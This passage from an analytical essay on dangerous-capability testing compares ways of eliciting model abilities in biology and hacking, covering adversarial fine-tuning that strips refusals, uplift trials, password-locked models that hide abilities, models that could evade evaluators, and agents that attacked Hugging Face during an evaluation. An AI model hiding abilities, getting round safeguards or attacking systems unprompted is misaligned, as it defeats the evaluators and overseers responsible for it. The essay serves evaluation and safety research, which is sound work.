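The researchers removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice could not have assembled. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges and reserved professional-level challenges for the test.

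The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The fine-tuned model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The fine-tuned model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

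Fine-tuning barely changed the hacking scores. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they got hints. Most failures came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix them. Other methods, including training on a stronger model's solutions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

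They compared the model with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both subjects. With T for the threshold and c(r_a) for the most this attacker could get out of gpt-oss, the argument is

c(r_a) ≤ o3's performance < T

The comparison with other open-weight models addressed how much the release would add to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI considered these findings when deciding to publish the weights.

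The argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. In biology, the fine-tuned model was close to o3, and OpenAI was already treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, so the error was on the cautious side. It also means the study did not show what a million dollars of training would do to DeepSeek R1.

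Wallace and colleagues point out that their training dataset was fairly small and their scaffolds were simple. An attacker with less computation but a better scaffold engineer might therefore have got better hacking performance from the model. The study sets an upper limit on what attackers could do only if OpenAI's team was at least as capable as the attackers in every respect, and this is most doubtful for scaffolds.

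OpenAI shared an early draft with outside reviewers. METR (2025) examined whether the method could show that fine-tuning would bring gpt-oss to the High threshold under certain threat models. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

Testing of this kind has since become a recommended practice. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release, and want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do rather than what it does as published. They are more doubtful about comparisons with existing models, because each release may add only a little risk but a series of releases can add a lot. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning, and expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

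### "Could fine-tune" covers several levels of skill

| Work | Cost of computation | What else the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 work described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* | Under $0.20 | Ten examples and access to a fine-tuning service | Weakened the model's safety training |
| Wei and colleagues | Under $36, whichever technique the attacker chose | Practice tasks that show when the agent has succeeded, and software to run them | Over 40% better on easy hacking puzzles, mostly from techniques other than fine-tuning |
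| Wallace and colleagues | Assumed budget of at least $1 million | Specialist engineers, training software and expert data | Large gains in biology, hardly any in hacking |

The attackers in all three rows can change a model's weights, so they would all reach the fourth tier of Zhang's scale for skill with AI. Yet the attacker with the largest budget could spend about five million times as much as the one with the smallest. If a threat actor profile includes only "could fine-tune", testers can't tell whether to set aside an afternoon or hire a team of engineers.

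Higher spending did not reliably produce larger gains. The $36 attacker improved the model's hacking performance by over 40%, while the million-dollar attacker hardly improved it. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Wei and colleagues used a baseline of one attempt at each puzzle, so the benefit of trying again counted as a gain. Wallace and colleagues apparently gave both the original and the fine-tuned model 12 attempts, so their baseline included that benefit. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which left less for an attacker to add. Testers can't assume that expensive fine-tuning will add little to one model because it added little to another, especially if the developer trained the new model less.

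Tse and colleagues divide the people who use open weights into four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can do light fine-tuning with public tools on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computation comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much computation and expertise.

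Running such a model is not very expensive, though. At the $4.50 an hour that Wei and colleagues paid for each H100, the 20 chips needed to load Kimi K3 would cost about $90 an hour, which a small criminal group could afford for a few days. Fine-tuning would usually need more memory and therefore more chips. Even so, the group may have more trouble finding someone who can set this up than paying for it.

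Attackers can use a fine-tuned model that someone else made. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A test of an open-weight model should therefore include fine-tuning even if it represents amateurs who don't know how to train models.

In a test of an open-weight model, participants standing in for amateurs should therefore get a version without refusals, along with any improvements others are likely to publish. They shouldn't get a version that took a million dollars and private data to make, unless someone who could make it would release it. For a small group with one good engineer, testers could allow that engineer a week and a few thousand dollars of compute. A test that represents a state or a large criminal organisation needs something closer to OpenAI's study, with more work on the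 scaffold.

### Abilities a model hides and abilities it lacks

How much skill fine-tuning takes also depends on whether the model already has the ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They compared ways of recovering abilities hidden in models that imitate a much weaker model unless given a password. METR had suggested using such models to check a test procedure.

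For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Poor solutions recovered less, however many the researchers used. When they had no solutions and could only mark the model's answers as right or wrong, training worked only if the model sometimes got an answer right by itself. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak one, so it produced too few correct answers to learn from.

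Greenblatt and colleagues caution that real models may hide abilities in more complicated ways. In a small experiment, unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as much data when models had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later.

Later research on safeguards has found a similar difference between hiding knowledge and never learning it. Tse and colleagues review work on "unlearning", training meant to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tends to obscure the knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Models resist malicious fine-tuning far better when developers filter hazardous material out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), however, describes filtering as only "sometimes" robust.

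Removing only some of the hazardous text from a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model was no worse at biology than Wallace and colleagues expected from its general ability. Even thorough filtering doesn't stop an attacker from supplying the missing information in a prompt or letting the model search for it. Testers should therefore give a filtered model web access and any documents an attacker could obtain.

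Training the missing knowledge back into a filtered model takes much more than ten examples. The attacker has to find suitable material and notice when it is wrong or incomplete, so an engineer who knows nothing about biology would need a biologist's help.

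## Subject knowledge: choosing the people who take part in a test

In an automated test, the testers write the prompts and build the software, so the score shows what they can get from the model. An uplift trial compares people working with and without the model. The participants decide what to ask, which answers to trust and when to give up, so the result shows what people like them can get from the model. Zhang notes that automated tests, uplift trials and expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model) each build in their own assumptions about the attacker.

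Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one published uplift trial across seven companies as of mid-2025, from Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

Groups this small can easily miss a large effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without a model and 30% succeed with one. In a trial with ten people in each group, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it about one time in five.

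### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests.

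The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them each task's goal but not how to reach it, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

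A difference of one person is very weak evidence in either direction. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

After the trial, they therefore pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that access to models multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could have reduced that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but the estimated probability that they helped at all was 86%.

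Some of the detailed results also suggest modest help. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days earlier. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People who used them asked for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

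The participants did not use the models very intensively. They averaged 23 prompts a day, and 40% never uploaded a picture, although judging whether cells are healthy is partly a visual skill. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI's small cap for a single attempt at a hacking task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any individual model.

### Novices answering written questions

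A team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley got a very different result on written and programming tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*; a different Zhang). They had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without, in alternation. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically attempted one longer task each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

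In Zhang and colleagues' study, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each group. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

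But models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. The table compares their scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Novices' score divided by models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% | 0.70 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) | 1.00 |
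| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | 1.32 |

On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half of what they would have scored by copying a strong model's answers. They had several models to choose from and could not easily tell which was right. Most tried to check the answers, which may have led them to reject correct ones. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The novices' scores therefore reflect weak elicitation as well as a lack of biological knowledge.

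However, a model's own score is not a safe upper limit on what a novice can do with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices beat even the best model. They had much longer to work and could combine several models, whereas each model on its own answered a single simple prompt. A few participants also found exam questions posted online, which may have helped them.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that uplift studies test people alone, the model alone, and people using the model. If Zhang and colleagues had not tested the models alone, they would have seen that novices benefited greatly from the models, but not how much more the novices could have got from them.

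### Why both results can stand

Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences between models probably don't explain the results. But the tasks were very different, because participants in the written study only had to submit an answer, while those in the laboratory had to keep cells alive and carry out long procedures by hand. CSIS makes the same contrast with an AISI study, in which non-experts using a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, though writing the protocol is only part of producing the virus.

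The two studies also left different amounts of room for improvement. In the laboratory, 55% of people without AI models succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8. On one written virology test, people without models scored 5%, which left room for a nearly twentyfold increase. The full laboratory sequence also left plenty of room for improvement, but the trial was too small to measure the models' effect on it well.

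Models can therefore be very helpful with written biology while giving novices only a modest advantage in the laboratory. Whether the laboratory result is reassuring depends on how much uplift a developer will accept. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend setting that limit beforehand and then showing that the effect falls below it, instead of treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The upper end of Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task is 2.62, so their trial is evidence against a fivefold increase but not against a doubling. It also provides little evidence about models released since.

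### Experts as stand-ins for a well-resourced team

Developers choose experts as participants when a test represents a state laboratory or a group that employs trained scientists. Anthropic does this in tests for the higher of its two biological and chemical thresholds. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes both thresholds. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher one, CB-2, could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

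Anthropic treats its recent leading models as having reached CB-1. It had already added protections for Claude Opus 4 because, as Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* explains, the company could no longer rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. Another trial with novices would therefore be unlikely to change Anthropic's safeguards. The open question is what the models add to a team of specialists.

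The most recent evidence comes from a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to passages quoted by Zvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, teams using the model had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it.

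No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but it overestimated how original its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Zvi agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

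The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model, because people can misjudge how much a model helps them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that models would have helped, while those with models became less convinced. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted that 27% of novices with models would complete the central tasks, about five times the actual figure.

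The feasibility scores are more informative. If specialists using the model could not write a feasible plan, a team with less knowledge probably couldn't either, at least in the same time. But a state programme would have months instead of 16 hours. Some of the operational problems the teams reported also involved particular products and tools rather than the model's abilities. A patient attacker could fix those, so the low scores may partly reflect the conditions of the test.

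Another weakness is the small number of experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the previous version, notes that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but were concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of this finding.

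The reviewers also suspected under-elicitation in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that a suitable scientist would cost $150 to $250 an hour, which values each participant's time at $300 to $750. A larger token budget might have raised the model's score, so the comparison could overstate the evidence that the model falls short of an expert.

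Anthropic had reached similar conclusions about other models. *Section 2*, which summarizes its report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes red-teaming by more than a dozen experts. Their median rating for uplift was 2 out of 4. The model saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. *CB Threat Models* describes a separate trial that asked participants to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Nobody produced a plan that was both credible and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) found that several weaknesses the company had identified in Mythos 5.1 remained.

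Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2, which affects who should take part in a test. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's models may therefore give relevant actors significant uplift without reaching the new threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier description referred to moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

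Testers could measure significant help by comparing expert teams with and without the model. To measure whether the model can substitute for a scarce specialist, they would need one team with the model but no specialist, and another with the specialist. If a team with both did well, nobody could tell whether the expertise came from the specialist or the model. Poor results from such a team are easier to interpret, because the model was not enough for the team to succeed even with a specialist present.

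### Training, practice and hints

After recruiting participants, testers can still change which attackers the group represents through the training and practice time they provide. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using models, including how to write prompts and deal with false answers. The sessions that followed totalled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and participants could not study the tasks between sessions. Many of the terrorist plots described earlier took longer than the eight-week trial, so a determined novice might have far more time to practise.

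Participants in the laboratory trial couldn't message anyone for advice, though a real attacker might, but the researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and the materials they needed. The result therefore applies to a novice who already has a laboratory, and may overstate the chances of a novice who would have to build one. An attacker would also care a great deal about getting the answer right, while Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour, with no bonus for better answers.

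Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers specify in advance conditions such as training with the model, scaffolds, extra computation, fine-tuning and repeated practice, and vary them where possible.

Testers can also use hints to stand in for prior knowledge. If they want to represent a virologist but have only novices, or are testing the model by itself, they can supply a fact or document that a virologist would already have. In an uplift trial, both groups should get the hint, because a virologist would know it with or without the model.

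Giving participants information they would otherwise have to find can change whether a test shows that models help. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the paper that described the method they needed. Participants with models scored 53%, against 58% for those without, and this was the only one of the eight tests on which models did not help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have been most useful for finding the paper. The result is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused requests.

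In an invented example, 10% of novices find the right paper by themselves and 60% find it with a model. Half of those who have the paper can solve the problem, with or without the model, so the model raises success from 5% to 30%. If the testers hand everyone the paper, 50% succeed in both groups and the model appears useless. That result is right for a virologist who already has the paper, but it badly underestimates the danger from novices.

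A hint can also help too much. If it supplies something the attacker neither knows nor could find, the model gets credit for work the attacker couldn't have done. So testers should be able to explain how an attacker with the profile they chose would have obtained each hint.

### Novices who get better at using models

One objection to novice trials is that they understate the risk, because people are still learning how to use models. The written study supports this. On most of its tests, participants with models improved the longer they worked, and their scores were often well below what the models could achieve alone. Hong and colleagues also caution against using their trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because future novices may have better tools and be better at using models.

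Their data don't show that using the models more is enough, though. Participants who used more tokens were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. To find out what training achieves, a trial would have to assign different amounts of it at random.

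Replacing the novices with experts would overstate what novices could do. An expert can notice a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and fix a plan that is nearly right. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason models have helped trained researchers more than they helped the novices in the trial. A high score from experts therefore shows that the model is useful to people with their knowledge, but not how useful it would be to a novice.

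The objection is about skill with models, but experts also have subject knowledge. Zhang's taxonomy of attackers separates the two, and a trial can too. Testers could recruit people who know no biology and randomly assign them to four hours of training with models, four weeks of training, or four weeks plus a good scaffold. If success rises with training, the developer should base its estimate on the best-trained group. If success hardly changes, a lack of biology knowledge or laboratory technique is probably holding the novices back, and better prompting won't help them much.

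Running all of this in a laboratory would be expensive. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group, and that turned out to be too few. Testers could use written tasks to compare the different kinds of training, then run a laboratory trial with only the most skilled group and a group without AI models. For the skilled group, they could recruit programmers who use models every day but have never worked in a laboratory.

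## Match, exceed or seek the ceiling: the arguments

Testers who base their budget, tools and participants on an attacker's profile are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Severe harm from a model comes through people who misuse it.
2. What those people can get from the model depends on their resources.
3. Testers can reproduce those resources.

If all three hold, and testers with an attacker's resources can't get dangerous performance from the model, then the attacker can't either. The developer can therefore release the model without extra safeguards.

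Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this kind of argument an inability safety case. They warn against a naive version, in which a developer assumes that nobody can misuse a model because its own staff couldn't. An attacker might try much harder. The matching standard addresses this by requiring the staff to try as hard as the attacker would.

Matching also limits what testers have to do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that, for misuse, testers need to consider only what people can draw out of a model, even if it could do more. Matching also lets outsiders check a company's reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies partly on how well they justify their elicitation as a match for attackers' efforts. Microsoft's policy scored 75% on this point because it ties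 effort to attackers' resources but doesn't state its assumptions about those resources.

### Attackers with secret abilities

Barnett and Thiergart, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that testers have to be better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous capabilities. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs, who lack money and expertise, but perhaps not states. Governments keep the abilities of their best teams secret, so a company can't tell how good its own team would need to be.

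Testers can use a version of the model without safety training, and they can fine-tune it. With this access, a smaller team might get more out of the model than a larger team of attackers using the public service. But this advantage disappears if the attackers get the weights. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed that determined states could steal the weights of leading models, or might already have done so. A developer that relies on its testers' special access therefore also has to show that its security would stop the attackers it is worried about.

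One reply is that a state may have little use for the model. Let b_a be how well actor a can do without the model. With c(r_a) as the actor's best performance with it, the gain is

c(r_a) − b_a

Suppose a hobbyist scores 5 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks without a model and 40 with it, while a state team scores 85 without it and 92 with it. The state team scores higher, but the model adds 35 points for the hobbyist and only 7 for the state team. Shah and colleagues define a threshold by how much a model increases someone's ability to cause harm, so by their definition the hobbyist may be the greater concern.

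Similarly, Barnett and Thiergart themselves argue that if a model is no better than a state's own experts, the state may find it easier to use them than to spend heavily on elicitation. This stops being true once models surpass those experts or make attacks much cheaper to automate. Even a model worse than the experts could be valuable if it lets a state attack far more targets.

Barnett and Thiergart wrote this in December 2024. Less than a year later, the state-backed group GTG-1002 had Claude do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in its hacking campaign. If its operators' time was the main limit, doing only 10 to 20% of the work themselves would let them run five to ten times as many operations. The score in the hobbyist example wouldn't reflect that increase, because it measures how hard a task the team can manage rather than how many victims it can attack.

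In biology, the reply is stronger. Graders scored no plan by specialists using Claude Mythos 5.2 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was far from replacing a state's scientists, at least in a 16-hour exercise. But Zhang quotes Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that its existing methods might soon be unable to rule out the next threshold at all. It has since reworded that threshold and judged newer models to be below the new version.

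A company can't credibly claim that its testing matched what the best state teams could do. It can leave those teams out of its claim and explain why, for example by arguing that the model adds little to what they can already do. Otherwise it has to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold for those teams.

### Techniques that one person finds and thousands use

A profile describes what one attacker or group has, but attackers can copy from far more skilled people. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, built software around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters to look for weaknesses in a program. The full system found all nine weaknesses that the researchers had planted. Without the hand-built parts, the model confirmed none by crashing the program, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

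The scaffold took months of work and specialist knowledge, so a typical attacker could not have built it. But anyone can copy a scaffold once it is public. The researchers had improved theirs over five versions against this one program, so the perfect score doesn't show how well it would work on other programs. Still, the experiment shows how much of a system's ability can come from the software around the model.

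Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolds. Using 192 chips for seven days and an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown weaknesses in a web browser, which the browser's maker confirmed. The run took 32,256 chip-hours, which would cost about $145,000 at the $4.50 an hour that Wei and colleagues paid for an H100. If the people who run such a search publish the scaffold, an attacker with $1,000 can use it for free. A test limited to what the attacker could have discovered with $1,000 would therefore be much too weak.

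The same model solved between about 20% and 80% of a set of 89 command-line tasks, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. An amateur attacker can look up the rankings, so testers who represent one should use the best public scaffold they can find.

Let P_t be all the techniques, software and altered models that are public on date t. The matching claim then becomes

c(r_a + P_t) < T

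where T is the threshold score. P_t keeps growing even if the attacker's own resources stay the same.

Redwood Research replies that testers can use the same publications and rerun the test. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists reasons to re-test a model, including new agent frameworks, new ways around safeguards, and changes by the developer, such as opening a fine-tuning service.

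Re-testing always leaves a gap, though. If someone publishes a much better scaffold, and the developer needs three weeks to test it and another week to add safeguards, attackers will have had the scaffold and the unprotected model for four weeks. Testers also can't study techniques that circulate only among criminals. They may see signs of such a technique in the developer's usage records, but probably only after someone has used it.

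Re-testing also helps only while the developer keeps control of the weights. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to show before release that c(r_a + P_t) will stay below T for as long as people use the model, which requires forecasting what its users will invent.

These arguments don't require testers to match the combined labour of everyone who uses the model. Thousands of users will mostly try the same few ideas, and an attacker needs only the best idea that someone has shared. But the people who find that idea may be professional researchers with no harmful intent, so a list of threat actors wouldn't include them.

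### When the model supplies the missing skill

The premise that attackers' resources limit what they can get from a model is weaker if the model can do the skilled work itself. Suppose we could put skill with AI on a single scale, with s_a for the attacker's own skill and s_m for the skill the model can supply when asked. The attacker's effective skill is roughly

max(s_a, s_m)

If a novice has a skill level of 2, a good engineer has 6 and the model can supply 7, both work at 7. Their difference in skill no longer affects what they can get from the model. Only differences in money, time, equipment and access to the model do.

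In hacking tests, models can already redesign their own scaffolds, and operators can get better results just by paying for more tokens. But a model that can write an attack program for a novice still can't do the novice's physical lab work, such as handling cell cultures.

Testers can allow for this without giving up the matching standard by giving the model an instruction that a novice might write and the novice's token budget, then letting it do the rest.

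Barnett and Thiergart expected that future models might depend less on scaffolds as developers trained them to act as agents, although they called this very uncertain. If they are right, novices will get closer to a model's best performance, and the choice of testing standard will matter less. That gap would probably stay wider in biology, where much of the skill is manual.

Letting the model help its user doesn't cover harm that nobody intended. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation without any criminal directing them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model pursuing its own aims might use abilities that testers failed to draw out. For this kind of harm, the developer needs to know both what the model is inclined to do and the most it could do with the tools it will have. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a reliable way to measure those inclinations. They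 accept the comparison between testers and attackers only for misuse.

### Whether a ceiling test can find the ceiling

Developers who respond to these gaps by ignoring attackers and looking for the model's highest attainable performance can't tell from a test whether they have found it. For example, Glazunov and Brand achieved a twentyfold improvement on a set of cybersecurity tests. According to Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of software weakness, but with a new scaffold it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several. Testers could not have known from the first result how far they were from the ceiling.

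*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more formally that tests of behaviour put a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit unless the model cooperates. If a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability. Testing it harder won't reveal the ability, but an evaluator that can make finer distinctions might. A developer that claims to have found the ceiling is therefore assuming that the model isn't hiding any ability.

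Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a stronger objection to the ceiling standard than to the others. Testers can support a claim about a gang with $60,000 without knowing the most the model could ever do, but they need a team at least as good as the gang and a model that behaves the same way for both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that even then, a failure to find danger is useful only if the test would probably have found it in a dangerous model.

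More effort also doesn't help testers who have chosen the wrong task. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genetic data as well as text might identify biological threats that people have missed. Testers who work only on known pathogens might never find out whether a model can do this, even with an unlimited budget. Whichever standard they follow, they have to think of a route to harm before they can test it.

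### The cost of too little effort and too much

Testing with too little effort can miss a danger, and testing with too much can lead a developer to restrict a model for people who could never have misused it. Extra testing also delays the release of a model that could help doctors, programmers or network defenders, and it takes up the time of engineers who could be building safeguards.

Shah and colleagues describe elicitation as finding what a model can do with an effort comparable to a motivated attacker's. A developer could be cautious and put in more effort than the attacker, counting the quality of the work as well as the hours, but they think this is "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They consider the right amount an open question and don't give a figure.

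When the test is of safeguards rather than capability, they give the team trying to break the safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may work much harder. This suggests that testers may be able to meet the standard of exceeding attackers without working more hours, if they know how a model was trained or have a version that never refuses.

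The balance between the two errors depends on what the safeguards cost. Let π be the chance that attackers could take the model over the threshold, L the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and D the cost of adding them. If L already allows for the chance that someone actually tries, adding safeguards is worthwhile when

πL > D

Suppose L is $2 billion. If the safeguards cost $20 million in development and lost business, they are worth adding when π is above 1%. A matched test that left a 5% chance of danger would not justify going without them. If the only effective safeguard were to keep the model private, at a cost of $500 million, π would have to be above 25% to justify doing so, and the same test would therefore support release. These calculations treat safeguards as fully effective and put deaths and money on one scale, which many people would reject.

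When safeguards are easy to add, a developer may not need a high-effort test, because it can assume that the model is dangerous and add them. Riegler and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They reason that a developer can measure only the capabilities that its own prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning bring out, so restricting access to a model is a rational hedge against what others might find. They still criticise relying on restrictions alone, because attackers can build strong systems around other models.

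Events in June 2026 show the harm a restriction can do. A US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turned both off for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the government was responding to a way to bypass the safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government lifted the directive less than three weeks later, after its researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

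Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the directive didn't result from testers trying too hard. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, every customer lost access while attackers lost very little. Riegler and colleagues note that the two sides had no shared way to measure how much the trick added to what people could already do. CSIS similarly says that tests in general should assess how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm.

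Extra effort can also inflate a score. METR (2024) warns testers not to fine-tune a model on solutions to the test tasks, because it may then repeat memorised answers. A team under pressure to find the highest possible score might use training data very close to the test, and would then report an ability that the model doesn't have on new problems.

Developers can reduce the work by starting with tests that take less effort, as in the Frontier Model Forum's series. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation at an early stage, provided the developer is running the full test properly by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. This works only if the early tests leave enough room for error that a dangerous model isn't mistaken for a safe one.

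### One model and three decisions

Suppose a developer has a closed model and tests it on 100 practice hacking tasks. If the score is below 50, it will release the model without extra safeguards. From 50 to 69, it will release the model but train it to refuse harmful requests and monitor its users. At 70 or above, it will give access only to organisations it has vetted. The developer is worried about a five-person criminal group like Zhang's, with $60,000 for computation and one week.

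| Standard | What the testers do | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Use the group's budget and the best public scaffold, adapted within the week | 44 | Release without extra safeguards |
| Exceeding | Have two professional engineers build a better scaffold, and double the computation | 57 | Release with refusals and monitoring |
| Ceiling | Spend another three months fine-tuning the model on private data | 76, and still rising | Vetted organisations only |

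All three teams measured the same model correctly, and the developer applied the same policy each time. The developer has to know where the extra points came from to choose between the decisions. Suppose the better scaffold added 9 points, the extra computation added 4 and the fine-tuning added 19.

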